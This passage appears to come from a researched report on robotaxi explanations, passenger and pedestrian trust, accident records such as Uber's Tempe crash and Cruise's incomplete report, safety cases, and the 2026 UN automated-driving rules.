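Confidence in the driving was almost 50% lower with the worst explanations than with the correct ones, although the driving was the same. It fell further when the wrongly described action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. Even with correct explanations, most people said they would rather take control.

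The loss of confidence may be reasonable. If the explanation comes from the same perception software that guides the brakes, an explanation that calls a pedestrian a cyclist suggests that the car misidentified somebody. If the explanation has little effect on the car's path, as was the case in some tests of driving models, the mistake reveals much less about the driving. A viewer can't tell which is true, and in this experiment the researchers had written the wrong explanations themselves.

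People were less willing to rely on the car in scenes they considered more dangerous. But among scenes they considered equally dangerous, they were more willing to rely on it when the driving looked difficult.

These viewers could see the pedestrian and compare three versions of each scene, which made the mistakes easy to notice. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and others in which people without expert knowledge tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. A passenger looking at her phone is in a similar position because she can't check the message against the street. A wrong explanation could leave her trust intact when it ought to fall. The experiment measured what people said about trust and reliance, not how they would act in a moving car.

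### When a car should stay silent

A car that explains everything will interrupt its passengers constantly. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a car that spoke at every event with one that spoke selectively. The 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. Most had never been in an automated vehicle.

For each of six situations, the researchers decided in advance whether the selective car would speak at once, wait 20 seconds or say nothing. They based this on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. In the table, the number before each arrow is the average rating (from 1 to 7) for the car that always spoke, and the number after it is for the selective car.

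| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car's message | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | None | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | None | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | At once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
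| Blocked drop-off point | Watching phone media | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching phone media | None | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Overall, selective speech reduced the interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14, but it also reduced the usefulness rating from 4.51 to 3.71. Delaying messages was a better compromise than omitting them, which deprived passengers of information they valued. Delayed messages were less intrusive but not significantly less useful.

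In the emergency vehicle situation, both cars gave the same message at the same moment, yet people rated the selective car as slightly more intrusive, by 0.56 points. This gives a rough idea of how much the ratings can vary for other reasons. The drops in the other five situations were much larger, from 1.46 to 2.27 points, so most of the reduction is probably real.

Average trust in the decision to speak or stay silent was almost identical for the two cars, at 4.95 and 4.96. But people who already trusted automated vehicles tended to prefer the selective car, while those who didn't tended to prefer the car that always spoke. One participant wanted an immediate message about events such as an emergency vehicle because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too." Others saw no need for the car to comment on things they could see through the windscreen.

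Silence therefore suits passengers who already assume the car has seen the pedestrian, but those who doubt it need some confirmation, even if a short acknowledgement might be enough. Hamid and colleagues measured opinions about the messages, not whether passengers understood the car's reasons or could tell a good decision from a bad one.

The right wording probably depends on the scene too. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the human-written explanations in the BDD-X driving dataset into 32 categories of driving situation and found that vocabulary and grammar varied between them. Their software matched human labels 91% of the time. Developers could use these patterns to write natural-sounding messages, but the researchers didn't test whether passengers would understand or trust such messages.

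A passenger watching the road can also get confirmation without words. If the car starts to slow as soon as its software detects a pedestrian, the passenger can feel the response and the pedestrian can see it.

### Movement that shows where a car is going

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls a robot's movement legible if it reveals the robot's goal early, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. This sense of "predictable" is narrower than the everyday one, because a pedestrian usually has to work out the goal before she can foresee the movement.

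A robot reaching for one of two objects side by side shows the difference between moving as people expect and making the goal clear. If you know its goal is the object on the right, you expect it to reach straight there. If you don't know, a straight reach may look much the same for both objects until the last moment. A reach that swings out to the right makes the goal clear sooner, as Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* illustrates, but it isn't the path you would have expected. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported their prediction that the two qualities can conflict.

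The same conflict can arise at a crossing. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 10 m/s, 40 m from a crossing where a woman is waiting, and intends to stop for her. It could do so in either of these ways:

| | Late braking | Early braking |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 seconds | Holds 10 m/s | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² to 5 m/s |
| Next 4 seconds | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops | Rolls at 5 m/s |
| Last 2 seconds | Already stopped | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops |
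| Speed the woman sees after 2 seconds | 10 m/s | 5 m/s |

If the robotaxi brakes late, it moves for two seconds exactly as it would if it were not going to stop. Braking early halves its speed in that time but makes the stop take two seconds longer. The driver behind can see the woman and expects the robotaxi to stop at the line, so he or she may find it odd that it slows so early and then keeps rolling.

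Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much the woman can learn from what she sees:

P(stopping | movement) = P(movement | stopping) × P(stopping) / P(movement)

Suppose a pedestrian initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a robotaxi will stop. In her experience, 60% of drivers who stop slow down early, as do 5% of those who don't stop. If the robotaxi brakes early, her estimate rises to 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 92%. During the first two seconds of late braking, she can infer much less from the car's movement.

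Her conclusion depends on local driving habits. In a city where 40% of drivers who don't intend to stop still slow down, the same early braking would raise the chance to only 60%. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite research in which people from different backgrounds responded differently to an automated vehicle's decisions to overtake or hold up others, and argue that vehicles may need to drive differently in different cultures. A company that expands to a new city may therefore have to check whether people there interpret its cars' movements the same way.

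Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that moderately exaggerated movements helped people recognise a robot's intention, but exaggeration beyond a certain point confused them and made them less confident. Similarly, a robotaxi that stopped 25 m before a crossing might make people think it had broken down or was dropping somebody off.

These experiments used robots, not cars in traffic. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested such movements while people worked physically alongside a robot, and reported better task performance as well as higher trust and comfort. This is stronger evidence than ratings alone, but the participants had agreed to work with the robot and knew the task, whereas a pedestrian may glance at a robotaxi for a second while talking to a friend.

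### Crossing in front of an empty driver's seat

When a car has no driver to make eye contact with, a pedestrian may look for other clues, and a passenger in the front seat could mislead her. If he is reading, she may take him for a driver who hasn't seen her. If he waves her across, she may think the car will wait, although he controls neither the brakes nor the software.

Studies reviewed by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues suggest that traffic rules and the vehicle's movement can partly make up for the absence of a driver. In one study, pedestrians trusted automated vehicles more at crossings with traffic signals than at crossings without them, because they expected the vehicles to always obey the law. Cyclists' trust depended most on the vehicle's speed and distance. Human drivers trusted a nearby automated vehicle more when the gap was larger, and less when relative speed or traffic density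 was higher.

In another study in the review, motorcyclists trusted automated vehicles more than human drivers, whom they criticised for speeding and failing to check blind spots. Their trust may be well calibrated if the vehicles do check more reliably. But believing that automated vehicles always obey the law is overtrust when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, and a child getting off that bus can't easily correct that belief.

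These findings concern what people said they trusted. To measure how a missing driver affects pedestrians' behaviour, researchers could drive the same car towards a crossing at the same speeds, with the driver sometimes visible and sometimes hidden, and record when pedestrians stepped off the kerb and how much time they had left before the car arrived. If people waited longer for the apparently driverless car, they would be more cautious but not necessarily safer, since hesitating halfway across could be more dangerous than crossing steadily.

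### Lights and words on the outside

A robotaxi could replace the driver's wave with a light or a written message on its outside, but people have to notice the signal and know what it means. A small child or somebody who can't read the language won't understand a written "Stopping", and a coloured light needs explaining. Even trained workers can miss such a signal, as two operators did in the Western Australian mine when they didn't observe the lights showing the trucks' mode.

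A signal that is right for one pedestrian can be dangerous for another. Suppose a robotaxi stops for a woman on the near side of a two-lane street and displays a walking figure. A man on the far side sees the figure and steps out, but another car, which the robotaxi doesn't control, is coming in the lane nearest to him. "Stopping" would be a safer message because it describes only what the robotaxi is doing, although the man might still take it as permission to cross.

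A signal that is usually right can also encourage people to stop watching the car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a light means "This car is giving way" and is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 encounters, perhaps because the software changes its plan after switching the light on. Pedestrians who also watch the car's speed notice the mistake in nine of those ten cases, so one steps in front of a moving car. Pedestrians who have learned to rely on the light notice it in only four, so six step out.

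If pedestrians misjudge three in 1,000 encounters without the light, the light makes crossing safer for people who keep watching the car and twice as dangerous for people who don't. A more accurate light would give fewer false signals but also give people less reason to watch the car. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to include some false signals in their tests and count how often people step out.

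Developers can reduce the risk by linking the signal to the brakes. If the light comes on only once the car is slowing, and the software can't release the brakes until it has switched the light off and waited, the signal should rarely conflict with the car's movement. It would then be close to a faithful explanation, because the same event would control both. But the light would come on later than one based on the plan alone, so it would add less to what the pedestrian can already see.

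### Whether explanations make anyone safer

If a voice makes passengers feel better about a car that drives exactly as before, the company gains customers but nobody on the street is safer. This objection is strong because most of the experiments with drivers and passengers measured trust, comfort or preference. Only Koo and colleagues measured driving, and the message their drivers liked best was not the one that led to the safest driving.

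More trust can also be harmful. Suppose a user expects a 90% success rate everywhere from the system that handles 99% of ordinary trips and 80% of trips through roadworks. She underestimates it by 9 points on ordinary trips and overestimates it by 10 in roadworks. If friendly explanations raise her expectation to 95% everywhere, she underestimates it by only 4 points on ordinary trips but overestimates it by 15 in roadworks. Since only 2% of trips involve roadworks, her average error falls from about 9 points to about 4. A researcher who looked only at the average would report better calibration, even though the user now overtrusts the system more where it is most likely to fail.

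Supporters of explanations can answer that trust affects which vehicles people choose. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. If 10,000 people each moved 1,000 miles of travel a year from human-driven cars to robotaxis, there would be about 31 fewer injury crashes a year at those rates. Even allowing for the disputes about the benchmark, distrust that keeps people out of safer cars therefore leads to more injury crashes.

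Raising passengers' trust is useful only if they come to trust the safer cars more. A pleasant voice could attract just as many passengers to a company with a much worse crash record. Passengers need crash records to compare the safety of robotaxis, and an explanation of one manoeuvre doesn't contain them.

Explanations seem more likely to improve safety when they tell people about a system's limits. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when the automation clearly demonstrated what it couldn't do. Du and colleagues cite two 2013 studies in which drivers who were shown how uncertain the system was knew its limits better and were more aware of the situation. A warning such as "This system often makes mistakes in roadworks" could lower the user's estimate of the system's reliability there from 90% to nearer 80% without changing her estimate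 elsewhere. If she is supervising the car, she can then watch more closely or take over before the roadworks.

Most of the experiments above could not have detected this benefit, because the driving was equally good whatever the explanation. Kaufman and colleagues removed three scenes with imperfect driving, and Du and colleagues programmed reasonable actions for every event. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the explanations, but it meant nobody could tell whether a change in trust was deserved.

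A test of whether explanations help people calibrate their trust has to vary the driving as well as the explanation. Researchers could show people a car that drives well and one that drives badly in roadworks, each with and without explanations. A useful explanation would raise trust in the good car and lower it in the bad one. If it raised trust in both, it would be promoting the cars without helping people judge them. Researchers could also count how often supervising drivers took over in time, and stop the scene to ask passengers and pedestrians what the car would do next.

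The participants would also need to be more varied. In the four experiments on drivers and passengers, the average age ranged from 21 to 27, and many or all of the participants in two of them were students. An 80-year-old passenger might not hear, understand or act on a message in the same way as a younger one, even though Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report no significant difference in average trust between younger and older adults in the studies they reviewed. The experiments also don't cover the children who cross in front of robotaxis on their way to school.

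## Accident records, investigations and approval to drive

Investigators and the officials who decide whether a vehicle may drive can sometimes check what a robotaxi's software detected, which passengers and pedestrians cannot do. How much they learn depends on what the car stored, whether the company hands over all of it, and what the law entitles them to request.

### What the records show and leave out

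Balcombe (2023), in *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, describes the "Molly Problem". A self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. The problem is what the vehicle should be able to recall. Balcombe chaired a group that worked on this question at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. In the survey he presents, 99% of people expected a record of when and where the collision happened, 96% expected to learn whether the software had detected Molly, and 91% whether it had detected her as a human. He doesn't say who answered the survey or how many did, so the percentages are only a rough guide to public expectations.

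Camera, radar and lidar data show what was in the street, including anything the software missed. The software's object list gives the label, position and speed of each object it detected. If Molly appears in the camera images but not in the list, perception failed, and if she appears in both, the fault probably came later. Planned paths show whether the software planned to brake too late or the brakes responded slowly. Engineers also need the exact software version the car was running, because a rerun with a newer one might show the car stopping for Molly when it actually hit her.

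None of these records explains why the software chose its path. If the list includes Molly and a lorry, and the planned path bends, an investigator still has to work out which of them the software was avoiding.

Balcombe's group proposed a common format in which every company's software would report the position, speed, size and label of each nearby road user, along with its confidence. Companies could keep their own internal formats and translate them into the common one. Investigators could then compare cars from different makers, though a translation might leave out something the car's planner had used.

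### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A test operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done.

| Time before impact | What the software recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects her, and the software labels her a vehicle |
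| 5.2 s | Lidar detects an unknown object that isn't moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, not moving, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, entering the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
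| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its label and partly from its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using those positions, so the object appeared to it to be standing still. Although the sensors detected Herzberg for more than five seconds, the software kept disregarding the earlier positions that showed she was walking across the road.

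At 44 mph, the car covered about 110 m in those 5.6 seconds. It needed about 28 m to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber's software allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the emergency, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. This assumes the brakes reached full force instantly, so the real impact speed would have been higher.

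Because Uber's software had separate modules, investigators could answer most of Balcombe's questions from these records. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, never labelled her a pedestrian, and recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. But the records don't show why the software kept changing its label for her. Investigators had to study the system's design to learn that it made no allowance for pedestrians who cross the road away from a marked crossing. Other evidence showed that the operator had been watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

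### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her further. Engineers at the consulting firm Exponent later found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to move the car out of the traffic lane to reduce risk.

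By the next morning, Cruise staff knew from the video that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, staff who met officials that day intended to let them see the dragging for themselves in the video, and didn't mention it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

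California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 cars to correct the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine, admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

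The recall dealt with the software fault within weeks, but it didn't settle whether Cruise's reports could be trusted. Officials who find that a company has left out the worst part of one crash have good reason to trust its other reports less, including any that show a low crash rate. Direct access to the car's recording might have prevented this loss of trust, since officials wouldn't have had to depend on what Cruise chose to tell them. A better recorder wouldn't have helped, because the car had recorded the dragging.

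### A safety case, worked through

Regulators have to decide on approval before most of the relevant crashes have happened, so they need a basis other than crash investigations. They increasingly ask for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's guide to the new UN rules, describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement of what the system achieves, the argument gives the reasons the claim should be true, and evidence supports each step.

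Suppose a robotaxi company makes this claim: "On streets with parked vehicles, the front of the car will not hit a person who walks out from between them." If the gap between the parked vehicles and the car's path is *g*, a person walking at speed *w* crosses it in *g*/*w* seconds. A car close enough to drive past in that time has its front clear before she arrives. Any other car must be able to stop. With a response time *ρ* and braking rate *b*, a car at speed *v* needs a distance of *vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*), which must be no more than the *v* × *g*/*w* it would otherwise have covered. Dividing by *v* gives:

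*v* ≤ 2*b*(*g*/*w* − *ρ*)

Take a gap of 2 m, a response time of 0.5 seconds, braking at 7 m/s² and a walking speed of 1.8 m/s, the average from one study in the IEEE working group's review. The highest speed is then 31 km/h, so the company limits its cars to 30. Its evidence would include track tests with dummies for the response time, brake tests, and fleet logs showing that the cars keep to the gap and the limit. An assessor would then vary the assumptions:

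| One change to the example | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| None | 31 km/h |
| Braking at only 5 m/s² on a wet road | 22 km/h |
| Gap of 1.5 m | 17 km/h |
| Person moving at 2.5 m/s | 15 km/h |
| Person running at 4.6 m/s | No speed is low enough |

The claim fails as worded because an average walking speed leaves out everyone who walks faster, and no speed limit protects somebody who runs out in front of the car. The company could limit the claim to people moving below a stated speed, then add a claim that any collision with a runner will happen at the lowest possible speed. It would also have to address people who walk into the side of the car, whom the formula doesn't cover.

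At a mine, the operator can ban parking beside a haul road and put up a barrier so nobody can appear within 5 m of a truck's path. Even if the truck brakes at only 3 m/s², the same formula allows 49 km/h. An inspector can measure the barrier and check the training records of everyone with access. The mine can change the site to make its assumption about people true, whereas the robotaxi company has to estimate how strangers behave and keep checking that estimate. The mine's evidence can also go out of date, as the unmarked intersection in Western Australia showed.

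### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, established a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, GTR No. 26. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the UK and the US voted for it, and that Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The forum also adopted a parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals.

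In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the new rules to enter into force within about a month. But according to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, Regulation No. 185 remains a draft for six months, then takes effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

The rules place five main duties on manufacturers:

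| Duty | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety management | Run audited procedures covering development, production and use |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk |
| Credible testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show how far the simulation can be trusted |
| Monitoring in service | Investigate safety-relevant events and report them to authorities |
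| Data storage | Record safety-related data and protect it against tampering |

An ADS must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley notes that the draft contained no numerical performance requirements and mandated no particular technology. Its requirements were broad, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Officials therefore need to be able to challenge an argument like the one about parked vehicles.

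### What must be recorded and what must be explained

GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists two kinds of data that the required recorder stores. The first is time-stamped events, such as switching the ADS on or off, leaving the operational design domain and starting a fallback. The second is continuous data around triggers such as collisions, including the vehicle's movement and sensor data. The May 2026 amendment that proposed 14 seconds of images also made them mandatory. The UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted a revised version before the vote.

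Authorities must be able to retrieve the recorder's data through an interface that follows a public standard. If a vehicle has controls for a human driver, its display must also show when the ADS was switched on and off. This reflects the recorder's purpose, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Review of the existing national / regional activities* describes as monitoring safety and identifying when the ADS was in control. Courts may use the data to decide liability, although that was not the designers' priority.

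In an October 2026 list of drafting problems, the UK said that the rules omit a record of "remote termination", in which somebody elsewhere disables the ADS. The UK also called the definition of a "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). That definition helps determine which events companies must report.

Most of the duty to explain falls on the manufacturer. According to Sidley, the manufacturer must justify the system in the safety case, investigate safety-relevant events and supply the information that authorities need to interpret recorded data. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that a proposal for the accompanying guidance also asks for a root cause analysis and an explanation of collisions during approval testing. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, but the guidance creates no new obligations.

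Users are entitled to much less. The ADS must tell them at once whether an attempt to switch it on has succeeded, but neither Sidley's account nor the UN summaries mention any duty for the system to explain individual driving decisions. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a reflection and nobody is hurt, the passenger apparently has no right under these rules to learn why. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group have proposed one narrow exception, which would require the ADS to tell the user why it abandoned a handover to a human driver.

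### What the UN left for later

The first version of the rules omitted remote assistance and signals to people outside the vehicle, according to a May 2026 list of future work. A later list adds end-to-end AI and the response to priority vehicles. These gaps closely match several of Waymo's failures, including the wrong answer about the Austin school bus. The European Commission has also proposed that companies prepare a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which would apply to a power cut like San Francisco's. The working group expects to deliver its final proposals by January 2029.

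A separate UN group is drafting rules for lamps that show when an ADS is driving. The lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. Surveys in Japan, the UK, the US and Germany found that about 70% of people wanted an outward sign of this kind. A pedestrian who saw the lamp would know not to look for a nod from the driver, but could not tell from it whether the car was about to stop.

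### Britain, the European Union and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company is legally responsible for how each vehicle drives. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. A company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information, and the offence is more serious if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. Similar conduct ended Cruise's service. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

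The EU's 2022 approval rules require manufacturers to get an authority's approval before they can sell a fully automated vehicle. The EU's AI Act adds little directly, because it leaves cars to vehicle law and applies only a few of its articles to them. However, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI include record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, and the Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, so it doesn't help someone hit by a robotaxi.

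The US does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which covers how well an automated driving system drives. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes, and it is seeking to renew a streamlined version of the order for three years. Companies have been able to keep the crash narrative and software version confidential, although these are two of the things outsiders most need. States can add their own conditions, and California's permits gave its DMV the power to act against both Cruise and Waymo.

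US support for the UN regulation doesn't make it American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give the UN a reason if it can't. Sidley says the US "almost certainly will not" adopt it, but thinks it may still influence regulators and companies.

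NHTSA (2025) has proposed a national programme in which companies would apply to operate, accept conditions and report on their vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks.

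China has gone further than the UN text. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

### Standards that companies may choose to follow

A company can ignore a technical standard unless a law, contract or permit requires it. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, such as hazards, maintenance and the behaviour of people nearby. It doesn't set a passing score, so following it shows that a company has considered these topics but doesn't show that its cars rarely crash. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), the British edition of an international specification, is also voluntary.

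IEEE 7001, published in 2022, is closer to what people usually mean by an explanation. It defines levels of transparency for five groups: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At the middle levels for users, a system can answer "Why did you just do that?" and "What would you do if...?". The proposed nuclear rover was designed to answer both kinds of question. But a system could give unfaithful answers to both, so compliance would still need tests like those on driving models.

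### Should regulators demand reasons?

Those who want only evidence of safe performance can point out that a car that explains its actions well may still crash more often than one that gives no explanations. If a law required written reasons, companies could train their software to write convincing ones, and in the editing experiments such reasons had limited influence on the path. The law could also push companies towards separate modules, whether or not those drive better.

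Regulators can get early warnings without an explanation of a vehicle's decisions. The European Commission tested simple measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it ranks a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. However, recognising a crash from the gap just before it is easier than predicting which fleet will have more crashes next year.

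The case for demanding reasons is strongest where performance data are scarce. If Arizona had asked Uber before the crash how its software handled a pedestrian who wasn't at a crossing, an honest answer would have exposed the fault. The fleet's crash record might not have exposed it for years. Reasons also matter after a remedy, since three of Waymo's remedies were in place when similar failures occurred. Japan wants the UN working group to consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, partly because their results are hard to reproduce and the root causes of their accidents are hard to find.

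The Netherlands proposes instead that officials audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and updates, without setting technical tests for the AI itself. Officials would not have to approve every new model separately, but they would rely heavily on the company's procedures, which were among the things that failed at Uber and Cruise.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the company, rather than the car, has the duty to explain. After a serious failure, the company would have to name a cause, and the authority would test it. If the company says that its software ignored school buses in one situation and no longer does, the authority can run the old and new versions on varied, randomly chosen scenes of that kind. The old software should fail where the stated cause predicts. If the new software passes all 60 scenes in a test, the rule of three puts its failure rate in such scenes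 below about 5%, with 95% confidence. That limit is far too high when children are getting off a bus, but 3,000 passes without a failure would lower it to 0.1%. A computer can run that many scenes, though the simulation must be realistic enough for the result to apply to the road.

For this test, the company must keep the sensor data, both software versions and any random settings needed to repeat a decision exactly, because the recorder in the car is not enough by itself. Companies with end-to-end networks could also comply, because an authority can change a scene and watch what the car does without being able to interpret the network.
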